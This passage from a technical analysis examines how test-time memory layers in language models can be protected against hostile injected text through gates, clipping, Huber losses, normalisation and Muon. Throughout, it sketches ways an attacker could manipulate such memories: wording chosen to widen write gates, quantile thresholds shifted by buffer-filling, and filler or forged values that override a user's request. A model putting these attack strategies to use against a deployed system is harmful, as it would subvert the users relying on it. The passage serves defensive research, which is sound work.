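where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the write helps later predictions, the derivative is negative and the outer loop raises the step size for tokens like this one. If the write does harm, the outer loop lowers it. The gate thus learns which tokens were worth storing in the training text. It may well learn to ignore boilerplate or strings of random characters, if the training text contained enough of them.

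Sun and colleagues train their models with the same data, recipe and next-token objective as any other language model. That objective does not specifically train the gate to close when fluent text contains a planted malicious instruction. The gate may even open wider for one, because a clear instruction in an ordinary document often helps predict what comes next.

Only the ceiling limits the step size for every possible text, because the attacker also chooses the gate's input. Someone who has the model's weights can search for wording that makes θ_lr · x large. If the gate averages 0.05 on ordinary text and the search finds a token that raises it to 0.95, that token's write is 19 times as large as it would be at the average step size. The search may be difficult in practice, because x also determines the key and the value, so wording that opens the gate can change what the memory stores.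 How difficult it is would have to be measured for each model.

Behrouz and colleagues mention a variant of Titans that needs less compute, in which all tokens in a chunk share one step size. A single hostile token would then have less control over its step size, but an attacker who writes the whole chunk would have as much control as before. They note that the variant is less expressive, and they did not use it in their experiments.

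Another weakness is that the gate's formula contains x but not W, while the residual depends on both, so the gate can't directly account for the size of the write. In a deep model, x carries some information about what lower layers have read from their memories, but nothing forces η down when the residual is large. With a ceiling of 0.1 and a key of length one, a residual of length 100 still allows a write of size 10.

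The gate also has no lower limit above zero. When layers are stacked, a hostile passage can change the inputs to the gates of later tokens and could push their step sizes towards zero. The memory would then fail to store a legitimate instruction after the passage, and a ceiling would not prevent this.

### Training the gate on corrupted text

The outer loop could include malicious text. A trainer would insert malicious passages into the training sequences and keep measuring the error on the correct continuation. Storing a malicious passage would then raise L and make the derivative above positive, so the outer loop would lower the step size for such passages. The slow weights that compute keys and values would also adapt, so the benefit could extend beyond the gate.

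Training the gate on attacks seems worth trying, and it needs no change to the architecture. It would teach the gate to close for attacks that resemble the ones in training. An attacker can still search for wording that the trained gate lets through, so the trainer would have to keep generating new attacks against the current model, and each round requires differentiating through the inner-loop updates. Even if this works well on average, the ceiling would still set the worst-case step size.

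The published training recipes for these designs were developed for other purposes. Behrouz and colleagues train Titans on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality, which probably contains fewer malicious instructions than the web at large. Han and colleagues come closer to training on corrupted input. They train ViT³ for image classification with two standard methods of reducing overfitting, blending pairs of pictures and blanking out random patches. These changes are random, so they are much weaker than changes an attacker has optimised. ViT³ also uses a fixed step size, so it has no gate that training on them could adjust.

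### Using a fixed step size instead

A fixed step size removes the attacker's control over η entirely, but the chosen value affects how well the memory works. Han and colleagues tested fixed values from 0.1 to 10 in an image classifier. They started from DeiT-S, a small vision Transformer, replaced its attention with test-time memories and trained each version on ImageNet, a standard labelled image dataset. The memory was a two-layer network that took one gradient step on all of an image's tokens together. Small step sizes changed the memory too little to be useful and very large ones could make training unstable, so they chose 1.0.

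They then tried a sigmoid gate for each token, with a ceiling of 1.0, and found it generally less effective than the fixed value. This looks like the opposite of the result for language, but the comparison is flawed because the gate can only lower the step size. If θ_lr · x starts near zero, training begins with a step size of about 0.5. Small fixed step sizes also did worse, so some of the gate's disadvantage may come from a lower average step size. A ceiling of 2 would have made the test fairer.

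Another of their experiments shows that the number of steps matters as well as their size. Accuracy was 78.9 per cent with one pass over the tokens of each image, 79.1 per cent with two and 79.2 per cent with three. With four passes at the same step size, training diverged after reaching at most 57.0 per cent.

The best available figure for how much a fixed step size hurts language modeling is the 0.36-point reduction in perplexity that Sun and colleagues got from their gate. That figure combines two changes, because the outer loop both learned the step size and varied it between tokens. A carefully tuned fixed step size might close part of the gap, at least in a model of that size.

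## Gradient clipping and losses that discount outliers

A ceiling on the step size leaves the residual free, so a token with an extreme value can still make a very large write. Gradient clipping limits the residual and the key together. It began as a remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks, where one very long gradient could ruin a training run, as Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues recount in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026). Clipping by norm replaces a gradient g with

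clip(g, c) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

where c is the threshold. A plain gradient step changes the weights by η times the gradient, so

write size = η‖clip(g, c)‖ ≤ ηc

This holds for every text and for every kind of memory, linear or deep.

In the running example, where η is 0.5, the ordinary token's gradient has length 1 and the outlier's has length 10. Clipping with c = 1 leaves the ordinary token's write at 0.5. It shrinks the outlier's gradient to a tenth of its length, so the outlier's write falls from 5 to 0.5. The memory returns (1, 0.5) after either token, and would also do so after a token with the value (1, 1000).

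The bound still depends on η. LaCT's softplus step sizes have no maximum, so a clipped gradient with a step size of 20 could produce a write of 20c. Clipping after multiplying by η avoids this by limiting the write itself to c.

Clipping does not change the direction of a write. After a token with the value (1, −1000), the memory would return (1, −0.5), so the attacker still decides which way the answer moves. Clipping also leaves gradients shorter than the threshold unchanged. The small token described earlier had a gradient of length 0.1, so a threshold of 1 would not have changed its write of 0.05, which replaced most of a faint association.

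### The same limit as a loss function

Statisticians have long used a related device in regression, where a few wild data points can drag a fitted line away from all the others. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and grows only in a straight line for large ones. With r for the residual and δ for the point where the loss changes shape, it is

- ½‖r‖² if ‖r‖ is at most δ
- δ(‖r‖ − ½δ) if ‖r‖ is larger

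For a linear memory, the gradient of the first expression is −rkᵀ, as in the delta rule. The gradient of the second is −δ(r/‖r‖)kᵀ, in which the residual has been cut to length δ. Both cases together are

gradient = −rkᵀ · min(1, δ/‖r‖)

Clipping the squared-loss gradient at norm c gives −rkᵀ · min(1, c/(‖r‖‖k‖)). If the key has length one, this equals the gradient of the Huber loss with δ = c, so a linear memory behaves the same with either method.

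Clipping at c matches a Huber loss with δ = c/‖k‖, so it starts at a smaller error when the key is longer, while a Huber loss with a fixed δ has the same error threshold for every key. With root-mean-square normalisation and 64 dimensions, keys have length 8, so a Huber loss with δ = 1 allows a write of up to 8η, while clipping at 1 allows at most η.

The equivalence also gives the maximum gradient length required by the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues. A Huber loss is convex and its gradient changes no faster than that of the squared loss, so the bound holds under the same conditions as before, with c in place of L. Replacing one token therefore changes a linear memory by at most 2ηc, immediately or at any later time. For η = 0.5 and c = 1, this bound is 1, compared with 10 for the unclipped example.

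Clipping also slows repairs. Suppose a series of hostile tokens has moved the memory's answer to (1, 6), and later tokens carry the correct value (1, 0) for the same key. Without clipping, each correct token halves the error, so four bring it below 0.5. With clipping at c = 1, each correct token can remove at most 0.5, so reaching the same level takes twelve.

### Huber losses in the MIRAS framework

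In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) proposed Huber losses for test-time memory because squared loss is sensitive to outliers. Their framework, MIRAS, describes a memory by its choices of architecture, loss, rule for retaining old content and optimiser. They found that nearly all existing designs use either a squared loss or an inner product.

They give three versions, which treat the same residual differently. Take a unit key, δ = 1 and the residual (0.1, 10).

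| Version | Rule | What replaces the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Per component | cap each component at δ | (0.1, 1) |
| By length | cut the whole residual to length δ | (0.01, 1) |
| Switched | if the residual is longer than δ, use δ times the sign of each component | (1, 1) |

Only the version based on length is the same as gradient clipping. The per-component version also bounds the write, but the bound is ηδ√d for a value with d components.

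The switched version has the same bound and two odd effects. It gives every component the same weight, so with η = 0.5 the memory's first component moves by 0.5 even though the gap is only 0.1. The size of the write also jumps at the threshold δ. For a 64-dimensional value, a residual just below δ gives a write of about ηδ, and one just above it can give a write eight times as large. Behrouz and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth approximation to stabilise training, which softens both effects by an amount that depends on its steepness.

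Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Yaad on the switched version. Its memory is a two-layer network that ends in a normalisation step, so the bounds for a linear memory don't apply to it directly. The slow weights compute δ from each token, and the paper states no upper limit for δ. Someone who finds wording that raises δ can therefore weaken the protection, just as wording that opens a step-size gate can enlarge the write.

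Two related models, Moneta and Memora, have the same memory architecture as Yaad. Moneta's loss is the sum of cubed errors, and Memora's is a squared loss. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for models with 1.3 billion parameters, and average accuracy at finding one planted item in long distracting text.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Accuracy at finding the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaad | Huber type | 15.18 | 92.9% |
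| Moneta | cubed errors | 15.52 | 93.5% |
| Memora | squared | 15.90 | 92.1% |

The differences are small, and the models also differ in how they retain old content, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. Yaad, the Huber model, was not the best in the comparison most relevant to outliers, the planted-item test with synthetic filler. With 8,000 tokens of filler, it found the item 94.4 per cent of the time, while DeltaNet, which uses a plain squared loss, found it 98.6 per cent of the time. Behrouz and colleagues attribute Moneta's lead in this test to its robustness to noise. But Moneta's loss cubes the error, which increases the influence of outliers because the gradient grows with the square of the error. An error ten times as large produces a gradient a hundred times as long.

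A separate experiment removed parts of Yaad one at a time. The full model averaged 53.98 on language tasks. It scored 53.04 without the branch for large errors, which leaves a squared loss, and 52.19 with a threshold δ that did not depend on the input. The discount for outliers thus helped a little when the slow weights could adjust it for each token, but a fixed threshold, which an attacker couldn't influence, did worse than no threshold. The results table gives no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of about one point may be partly chance.

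None of these experiments injected outliers. They used ordinary web text, standard question sets and filler, so the scores show that a Huber-type loss is compatible with good language modelling, but don't measure how much harm the loss prevents when a text contains tokens chosen to produce extreme residuals.

### Clipping each token without slowing the model

Clipping a token's gradient requires the gradient's norm, but fast implementations never compute each token's gradient separately. They process tokens in chunks and compute the sum of a chunk's writes with a single multiplication of a matrix of residuals by a matrix of keys. For a chunk of 64 tokens and a 64 × 64 memory, the summed update has 4,096 numbers, while storing every token's gradient separately would take 262,144.

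This is easy to avoid for a linear memory, because the length of rkᵀ is ‖r‖‖k‖. The model can compute one scaling factor per token from these two lengths, multiply each residual by its factor, and then do the same matrix multiplication as before.

Token order is a bigger difficulty. In the exact delta rule, each residual depends on the memory left by the previous token. Without clipping, this dependence is linear, so an implementation can compute all the residuals in a chunk together. With clipping, the tenth token's scaling factor depends on the length of its residual, which depends on how much the model clipped the first nine. The model would have to compute the residuals one after another, leaving most of a graphics processor's capacity unused.

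Behrouz and colleagues avoid the problem by computing all gradients in a chunk, usually of 16 or 64 tokens, from the memory as it stood at the end of the previous chunk. For Yaad, they compute both the squared-loss gradient and the large-error gradient for every token, then use a mask to choose between them. The same method works for clipping and does not weaken the bound on each token, because the model applies the same gradient that it clips. However, it can clip different tokens than the exact rule would, since a residual that was large at the start of a chunk might have shrunk by the time the exact rule reached that token.

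When a memory uses an inner product as its loss, the gradient is −vkᵀ. This doesn't depend on W, so the model can compute every gradient's length in advance and clip it exactly.

In a deep memory, one token's gradient for each weight matrix is still the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so its length is the product of their lengths. The length of the whole gradient is the square root of the sum of the squares of the layers' gradient lengths. Suppose the first layer has an input of length 1 and an error signal of length 3, and the second has an input and an error signal that both have length 2. The layers' gradients have lengths 3 and 4, and the whole gradient has length 5, so clipping at c = 1 multiplies both layers' updates by 0.2. Clipping needs no extra backward pass through the memory, because the update already requires one to obtain the error signals.

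In a deep memory, gradient clipping is no longer equivalent to using a Huber loss. The residual is the error at the output, and backpropagation through the layers can enlarge it. In Yaad's memory, the error passes back through a normalisation step, whose derivative grows as the vector being normalised gets shorter. A residual of length 1 can therefore produce a gradient much longer than 1. Because a Huber loss caps the error only at the output, a firm limit on the write requires clipping the gradient itself.

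Clipping also affects the outer loop. Once a gradient is longer than c, making it longer no longer changes the write, so the slow weights receive no training signal through that write about the gradient's length, though they can still learn to change its direction.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold gives the clearest guarantee, because no text can change it, but it is hard to choose well. In the running example, a threshold of 10 would clip nothing, and a threshold of 0.1 would shrink both tokens' writes to 0.05. Residuals tend to be large at the start of a sequence, when the memory holds little, and smaller later. A threshold low enough to clip outliers late in a document may therefore clip almost everything at the beginning.

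A fixed threshold also leaves an error that reading more text doesn't remove. Suppose nine in ten tokens with a certain key carry the value 0 and one in ten carries the value 10. A memory that learns in small steps with a squared loss settles near the average, which is 1. With c = 1, the gradient from each rare token is clipped to 1, and the memory settles where 0.9 times its answer equals 0.1, at about 0.11. Nekrasova and colleagues prove a general version for ordinary training with heavy-tailed noise. They show that with a fixed threshold, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of the best solution, and that no analysis can shrink that neighbourhood by more than a constant factor.

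A clipping threshold can adapt to the usual length of the gradients. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, set it at a quantile of recent gradient lengths, the value below which a chosen share p of them falls. Their implementation keeps a buffer of the last S lengths and adds each new gradient's length before clipping. Ideally the quantile would be computed only from uncorrupted gradients, but the method cannot identify them. Merad and Gaïffas therefore advise keeping p below about 1 minus twice the share of corrupted data, or starting at 0.5 if that share is unknown.

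An attacker who can write many tokens in a row could move such a threshold in either direction:

- To raise it, the attacker fills the buffer with tokens that have long gradients. With a buffer of 100 and p = 0.5, it takes 51 of them to bring the threshold up to their length. With p = 0.9, it takes only 11. The buffer records lengths before clipping, so these tokens count in full even while the model is clipping them.
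- To lower it, the attacker fills the buffer with text that the memory already predicts well, such as a repeated sentence. The residuals shrink towards zero, and so does the threshold. The model then clips a legitimate instruction that follows to almost nothing. Harmless repetition, such as a long table, could have the same effect.

Recording the lengths after clipping would stop the attacker from raising the threshold, but once the threshold fell, it could never rise again. It is probably better to keep the quantile-based threshold and give it a fixed minimum and maximum. The maximum, c_max, gives a bound of ηc_max for every text, and the minimum lets legitimate writes still make some change to the memory.

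A relative threshold compares the size of an update with the size of what it changes. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, use one in a small network that refines its internal state over many cycles. If a proposed change is longer than 0.7 times the length of the current state, the network scales it down to that limit. The state is a vector of activations, but the rule would be easy to apply to fast weights. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested several of their stabilising measures by adding them in turn, but none of those comparisons isolates the effect of the 0.7 limit.

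In a test-time memory, a relative limit would depend on how earlier text had changed the memory. Each write could multiply the size of W by up to 1.7, so ten hostile tokens could make W about 200 times as large, and the limit would grow with it. If the memory were empty, the limit would be 0.7 times zero, and nothing could be written. Shakhvalieva and colleagues normalise their state after each cycle, which prevents such growth. In a memory with normalised weights, a relative limit would be almost the same as a fixed one.

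| Threshold | What determines it | How hostile text could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | the designer's choice | it can't |
| Rolling quantile | the lengths of recent gradients | by filling the buffer with long or short gradients |
| Relative | the current size of the memory | by enlarging the memory first |
| Learned, as in Yaad | the slow weights, from each token | by wording that produces a high or low threshold |

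Adaptive thresholds also weaken the stability result for linear memories. That result assumes two runs apply the same rule to every later token. If one hostile token changes the threshold, the runs clip later tokens differently and can drift further apart.

### A clipped update in a pretrained model

In-Place TTT updates the last matrix in a model's feed-forward blocks. In one evaluation, using the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, Feng and colleagues clipped each chunk's fast-weight update to a maximum norm of 0.00001 during inference. They did this to keep the accumulated updates from growing too large over long texts. Their training recipes also list "Gradient Clipping 1.0", which applies to the outer loop.

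The limit applies to each chunk as a whole, so a single hostile token could still account for most of the allowed update. It also applies before the update is multiplied by the step size. The sum of the updates can grow at most in proportion to the number of chunks. A text of 131,072 tokens has 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens, one of the two chunk sizes that worked best in tests on a smaller model. The summed updates then have a norm of at most 0.00128 before multiplication by the step size.

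The memory remained useful with this clip. On RULER, a set of tests for long contexts, the model averaged 77.0 per cent at 128,000 tokens, against 74.8 per cent without a test-time memory. At 4,000 tokens it was slightly worse, at 96.1 against 96.6 per cent. Feng and colleagues don't compare these results with an unclipped version or report how many chunks exceeded the threshold. If nearly all of them did, the clip worked as a normalisation that gave every chunk the same weight, and neither a hostile chunk nor an informative one could change the memory more than an ordinary chunk. Feng and colleagues did not test the model on hostile text, and the results for StreamTTT and MemDLM, which also clip in the inner loop, don't measure how much clipping limits an attack either.

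### Clipping and poisoned training data

The closest evidence on attacks comes from ordinary training, where an attacker corrupts some of the examples. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that poisoned examples tend to have much longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. It tests the private training algorithm of Abadi and colleagues as a defence, which clips each example's gradient and then adds noise. The defence reduced the loss of accuracy from attacks meant to damage a model in general, and it mitigated targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example. When attackers could use several poisoned examples for one target, the defence only made the attack harder.

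The result for single examples is encouraging for a test-time memory, because that attack also depends on one unusually strong update. But these experiments combined clipping with noise, which a test-time memory usually doesn't add. The finding about long gradients also describes attacks that were not designed to stay under a clipping threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold c can spread the same content over several tokens whose gradients are all shorter than c.

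### Clipping and wrong labels

Wrong labels are harder to guard against, because they can do harm without producing unusually large gradients. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping alone does not make a classifier robust to wrong labels.

A two-class classifier shows why. Let p be the probability it assigns to an example's label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient with respect to the classifier's score has size 1 − p. For a correctly labelled example that the model has learned, p might be 0.95 and the gradient 0.05. For a mislabelled one, p might be 0.01 and the gradient 0.99. Clipping at 0.5 roughly halves the mislabelled example's gradient, but it is still ten times as large as the correct one's, and it stays at 0.5 until the model begins to fit the wrong label.

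Menon and colleagues proposed a modified loss instead. The cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, and their loss caps the factor 1/p. With a cap of 2, the size of the mislabelled example's gradient is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Examples whose labels the model assigns almost no probability therefore have little effect under this loss, whereas under clipping they still contribute a gradient of constant size.

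Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, later compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy and with their own method, which limits the length of the classifier's vector of scores rather than the gradient. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, after corrupting the labels in several ways, and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows accuracy on test images in per cent.

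| Wrong labels in training | Cross-entropy | Capped loss of Menon and colleagues | Cross-entropy with limited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 86.7 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| 50%, random | 70.9 | 74.1 | 84.4 |
| 40%, between similar classes | 78.3 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| 40%, dependent on the image | 68.3 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| Real errors by human annotators | 72.9 | 76.6 | 82.1 |

The capped loss improved accuracy by about three to seven points. Limiting the scores helped more in every case, and helped by far the most when many labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues did not include gradient clipping by norm in this comparison.

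In a test-time memory, a wrong label corresponds to a false value under an ordinary key. A forged notice that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday may have a residual as long as a real notice's, so no threshold on the gradient can separate them. A loss that ignores extreme residuals would not separate them either, and would also ignore true information that differed greatly from the memory's prediction. The experiments with wrong labels had many correct examples of each class to outweigh the errors, but the date of a meeting may appear only once in a document.

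### Clipping on corrupted data streams

Merad and Gaïffas study a setting closer to test-time memory, because their learner sees each example once, in order. Fewer than half of the examples are corrupted, but their gradients can be arbitrary and even depend on the learner's current weights. For a strongly convex loss, they prove that quantile clipping brings the weights close to the best solution if the corrupted fraction is small enough. When the gradient noise has finite variance, the remaining distance grows roughly with the square root of that fraction.

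The experiments tested quantile clipping on linear regression with 128 parameters, with both the inputs and the target values corrupted, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The Huber loss failed when the inputs were corrupted. In linear regression the gradient is the residual times the input, and a Huber loss limits only the residual. The input corresponds to the key in a linear memory, so if keys have no fixed length, clipping the gradient limits the size of an update but a Huber loss alone does not. Constant clipping thresholds gave useful solutions, but progress was slow when the weights started far from the best ones. Quantile clipping was fast and accurate, and for strongly convex problems like this one, thresholds as low as the 10th or 20th percentile worked best.

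A second set of experiments used networks with one hidden layer, trained on real datasets in which 2 per cent of the examples were corrupted. Training without clipping was not robust, and training with some constant thresholds was slow or failed to converge. Quantile clipping at the 90th percentile reduced the test loss more steadily.

The main obstacle to applying these results to a memory is the timing of the corruption. Merad and Gaïffas assume that each example is corrupted at random, independently of the others, so clean examples keep arriving between the bad ones and pull the weights back. Hostile text usually arrives in one block. If an assistant fetches a hostile page of 2,000 tokens during a conversation of 20,000, the corrupted tenth of the stream arrives as 2,000 consecutive tokens. The user's question may come straight after the page, before any clean text has corrected the memory.

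## Normalised updates and normalised weights

Clipping shortens only long gradients, whereas normalisation gives a vector or matrix a set length and so also enlarges shorter ones. Designers normalise the inputs of a write (keys, values or the features inside a deeper memory), the update, or the fast weights after the update. Papers call all three "normalisation", although each limits something different.

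In the running example, the memory returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The ordinary token has the value (1, 1) and the outlier has the value (1, 10). The table shows how the memory's answer for that key after each token depends on which quantity the model rescales to length 1.

| What the model normalises | After the ordinary token | After the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The key | (1, 0.5) | (1, 5) |
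| The value | (0.85, 0.35) | (0.55, 0.50) |
| The update, before multiplying by η | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| The whole weight matrix, after the write | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.20, 0.98) |

The key already has length 1, so normalising it does not change the outlier. Normalising the value limits the residual to 1 plus the length of the memory's current output, but it also distorts the target. The first component of the outlier's value matched the memory's output before rescaling but not after, so the write damages that component too.

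Normalising the update gives both tokens writes of the same size. It would also raise the write of the earlier small token, whose gradient has length 0.1, from 0.05 to 0.5. Normalising the weights keeps the memory at length 1, but the outlier can still replace most of the memory's contents.

### Dividing the step by the key's squared length

A ceiling on η keeps the delta rule stable only if the key has a known length. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, remove this dependence by computing the step size from the key itself. For a linear memory with a squared loss, their Falcon models use

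η = β / (‖k‖² + λ + ε)

where β lies between 0 and 2, λ sets the amount of forgetting and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without λ and ε, this is a classical rule from signal processing called normalised least mean squares. A write then multiplies the residual by 1 − β for a key of any length, so the range allowed for β is exactly the stability condition.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues prove that each such write lowers the loss on the token just written, including the forgetting penalty, unless the gradient is zero. They add that this does not guarantee that the loss over the whole sequence will fall. For an adversarial token, a lower loss only means that the memory stores it better.

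The rule limits how far the answer for the written key can move, but not the write size, which becomes β‖r‖/‖k‖ and grows as the key gets shorter. For example, with β = 0.5, the key (0.01, 0) and the residual (0, 1), the answer for that key moves by 0.5, while the answer for the query (1, 0) moves by 50. Falcon's default settings largely avoid this by first normalising keys to a length of about √d. They do not normalise values, so the outlier in the running example would still move the answer for its key by about 5.

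Another Falcon variant averages the gradients of a short window of recent tokens and sets one step size for all of them. The step size's divisor is the largest eigenvalue of the window's average kkᵀ, which a single long key can dominate. With four keys of length 1 at right angles to one another, each token gets an effective step of β. If one key has length 10 instead, the divisor grows a hundredfold and the model writes the other three tokens at a hundredth of their previous strength. Normalising the keys beforehand also prevents this.

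These rules seem to do little harm to performance on ordinary text. Among models with about 130 million parameters, Falcon with a squared loss reached a perplexity of 17.10 on educational web pages, against 17.84 for DeltaNet and 17.32 for Gated DeltaNet. On Wikipedia text it reached 33.00, between DeltaNet's 34.19 and Gated DeltaNet's 30.99. Falcon also pairs each value with the previous token's key, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

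### Capping features without enlarging them

The cap that Loo and colleagues place on the features entering ParaTTT's last layer is gentler. It projects each feature vector x onto the unit ball:

x / max(1, ‖x‖)

The projection works like clipping applied to an input. It shortens a vector of length 10 to length 1 and leaves a vector of length 0.1 unchanged, so it does not amplify faint features.

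With the features capped, their analysis also bounds how large the last layer's fast weights can grow. Suppose that no value is longer than V, that the layer's slow weights have norm at most w₀, that step sizes never exceed η, and that the forgetting rate never falls below α. Each token then adds new content of size at most η(V + w₀), while forgetting removes at least a share α of what is there. The fast part of the layer can therefore never exceed

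η(V + w₀) / α

With η = 0.1, α = 0.01 and V = w₀ = 1, that limit is 20, and one token adds at most 0.2 of new content. The bound holds only if the values are limited and the forgetting rate has a positive minimum. ParaTTT's basic design does not ensure either condition by itself, because it does not limit the values and its gate allows a forgetting rate of zero.

### LaCT's two update rules

LaCT, the large-chunk design of Zhang and colleagues, normalises at all three points. Its keys have length 1, its weights keep a fixed length, and its stronger version also normalises the update. The memory is a small network with three weight matrices, and its loss is the negative inner product of output and value. The basic rule processes a chunk of tokens in three steps:

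1. For every token, the model computes the gradient at the weights left by the previous chunk, multiplies it by the token's step size and adds up the results to get g. Each token has a separate step size for each of the three matrices.
2. The model subtracts g from the weights.
3. For every unit of the network, it rescales the vector of incoming weights to the length that vector had before the update.

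In short,

W ← Normalise(W − g)

The stronger rule applies Muon to the summed gradient first:

W ← Normalise(W − Muon(g))

Zhang and colleagues added the third step because weights that keep accumulating gradients tend to explode or lose older content. This step replaces an explicit forgetting rate.

### What weight normalisation leaves open

The third step restores each unit's weight vector to its previous length, so the vector keeps its initial length, which the outer loop learned, throughout the sequence. Text can change the vector's direction but not its length, which bounds the size of the memory. A unit's weight vectors in two runs can therefore differ by at most twice that length, but a difference that large is a complete reversal of the unit's weights.

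Weight normalisation lets a large write weaken unrelated associations. For example, if a unit has the weights (1, 0) and an update adds (0, 10), the sum (1, 10) has length 10.05, so rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.1, 0.995). A query of (1, 0) then returns about 0.1 instead of 1, although the update was at right angles to it. A delta-rule write in the same direction would have left that answer at 1.

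LaCT rescales the output it reads from the memory, but this cancels the loss only if every unit shrinks equally, and each unit shrinks according to its own update. Suppose two units both have the weights (1, 0) and only the second receives the large update. The output for the query (1, 0) then changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). This turns its direction by 39 degrees, which rescaling can't reverse.

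After an update of size s at right angles to a vector of length 1, rescaling the result to length 1 leaves 1/√(1 + s²) of the old content. This is 99.5 per cent for s = 0.1 and 71 per cent for s = 1. Text that produces larger updates therefore erases more. If the update size is limited to some s below 1, one update can turn the vector by at most arcsin(s), which is 30 degrees for s = 0.5.

Even then, differences between two runs can grow later. Suppose an early input has left one run with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0.995, 0.0998), a distance of 0.1. Both then receive the update (−0.9, 0), which nearly cancels the first component. After normalisation, the first run is back at (1, 0), but the second is at (0.69, 0.72), and the distance has grown to 0.79. Without normalisation, it would have stayed at 0.1. The contraction argument for the delta rule therefore does not apply to a memory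 with normalised weights.

### How Muon changes relative influence

Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are the matrix's singular values. Muon sets them all to about one and keeps the directions.

For example, a chunk written to a plain matrix memory might have two tokens, the first with key (1, 0) and value (10, 0), and the second with key (0, 1) and value (0, 1). With LaCT's loss and equal step sizes of 1, the summed update has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). Muon changes these to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cuts the first token's write to a tenth and makes the two writes equal in size. If the second value had been (0, 0.1), Muon would have made that token's write ten times as large.

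Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, it first divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then applies a Newton–Schulz step five times:

G ← 3.4445 G − 4.7750 (GGᵀ)G + 2.0315 (GGᵀ)²G

Each step changes a singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and keeps the singular vectors fixed, so its effect on two orthogonal gradients is easy to calculate.

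| Ratio of the two gradients before | Larger one after five steps | Smaller one after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Five steps enlarge a very small singular value about 485 times, so they can equalise singular values that differ by a factor of up to several hundred, but not more. Singular values that are not too small come out between about 0.7 and 1.2, and none can exceed about 1.2. For a plain matrix memory, one chunk's update can therefore change the answer to a query of length 1 by at most about 1.2, regardless of the values and step sizes in the chunk. This limits the effect of large inputs even though LaCT's step sizes are unbounded.

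The same operation strengthens small inputs that are unlike the rest of the chunk. Even if a hundred tokens repeat one association and their gradients add up to a size of 100, a single token with its own key and value directions ends up with the same strength. A hostile sentence could gain influence this way even if its gradients are too small to be clipped. The effect is weaker in practice, because a chunk usually holds more tokens than there are directions. The three-billion-parameter LaCT model has 768 dimensions per memory head and at least 2,000 tokens per chunk, so most tokens have to share directions.

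Muon does not equalise different values written to the same key. If a legitimate token has a value of length 1 and a malicious token with the same key has a value of length 10, their gradients add up to a single rank-one matrix, and Muon preserves the 10 to 1 ratio between them. A forged change to a meeting's date would probably have a key close to the original's, so a forged value of greater length would still outweigh the original.

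### Why absolute surprise no longer matters between chunks

Muon first divides the gradient by its size, so g and 1,000g give the same update. A chunk of boilerplate therefore produces as large an update as a chunk full of new information. Gradient size doesn't measure surprise under LaCT's loss, but it does under a squared loss, and Muon would remove that information from a memory that used one.

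Normalising the update disables part of the learned gate. Suppose the slow weights detect a hostile page and lower the step size of all its tokens from 1 to 0.001. If the page fills the chunk, the update stays the same. The gate helps only if the chunk also contains other tokens with larger step sizes, and even then Muon can restore directions that come only from the hostile tokens.

Each chunk also dilutes the ones before it. With LaCT's default initial values, a unit's weight vector has a length of about 1. A Muon update that uses every direction of a square matrix changes that vector by a length of about 1. If the update is at right angles to the existing vector, older content keeps about 71 per cent of its strength after one chunk and about 3 per cent after ten. The outer loop can slow this dilution by learning longer initial weight vectors. The dilution affects a hostile chunk and a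 user's earlier request equally, so an attacker could weaken the request with long, harmless-looking filler.

With momentum, the absolute size of a gradient matters again to some extent. LaCT's language models with Muon add each chunk's gradient to a decaying sum M and apply Muon to M. Suppose the momentum factor is 0.9 and later gradients point in other directions. Muon keeps enlarging what remains of an early gradient, so the model writes that direction again at nearly full strength with every chunk, until the remainder is a few thousandths of M. A gradient a hundred times as large stays above that level for 44 more chunks. LaCT computes the momentum factor for each token and averages it over the chunk, so one token has little control over it, but someone who writes the whole chunk has a lot.

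### Plain gradient descent, momentum and Muon compared

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules in language models trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens. All three include weight normalisation. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on three tests that hide a single item in long text.

| Model size | Update rule | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | Plain gradient descent | 70.5 | 35.9 | 18.2 | 9.8 |
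| 760 million | Momentum | 89.9 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 33.1 |
| 760 million | Momentum and Muon | 77.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 | 35.1 |
| 3 billion | Momentum | 97.1 | 78.5 | 55.3 | 40.6 |
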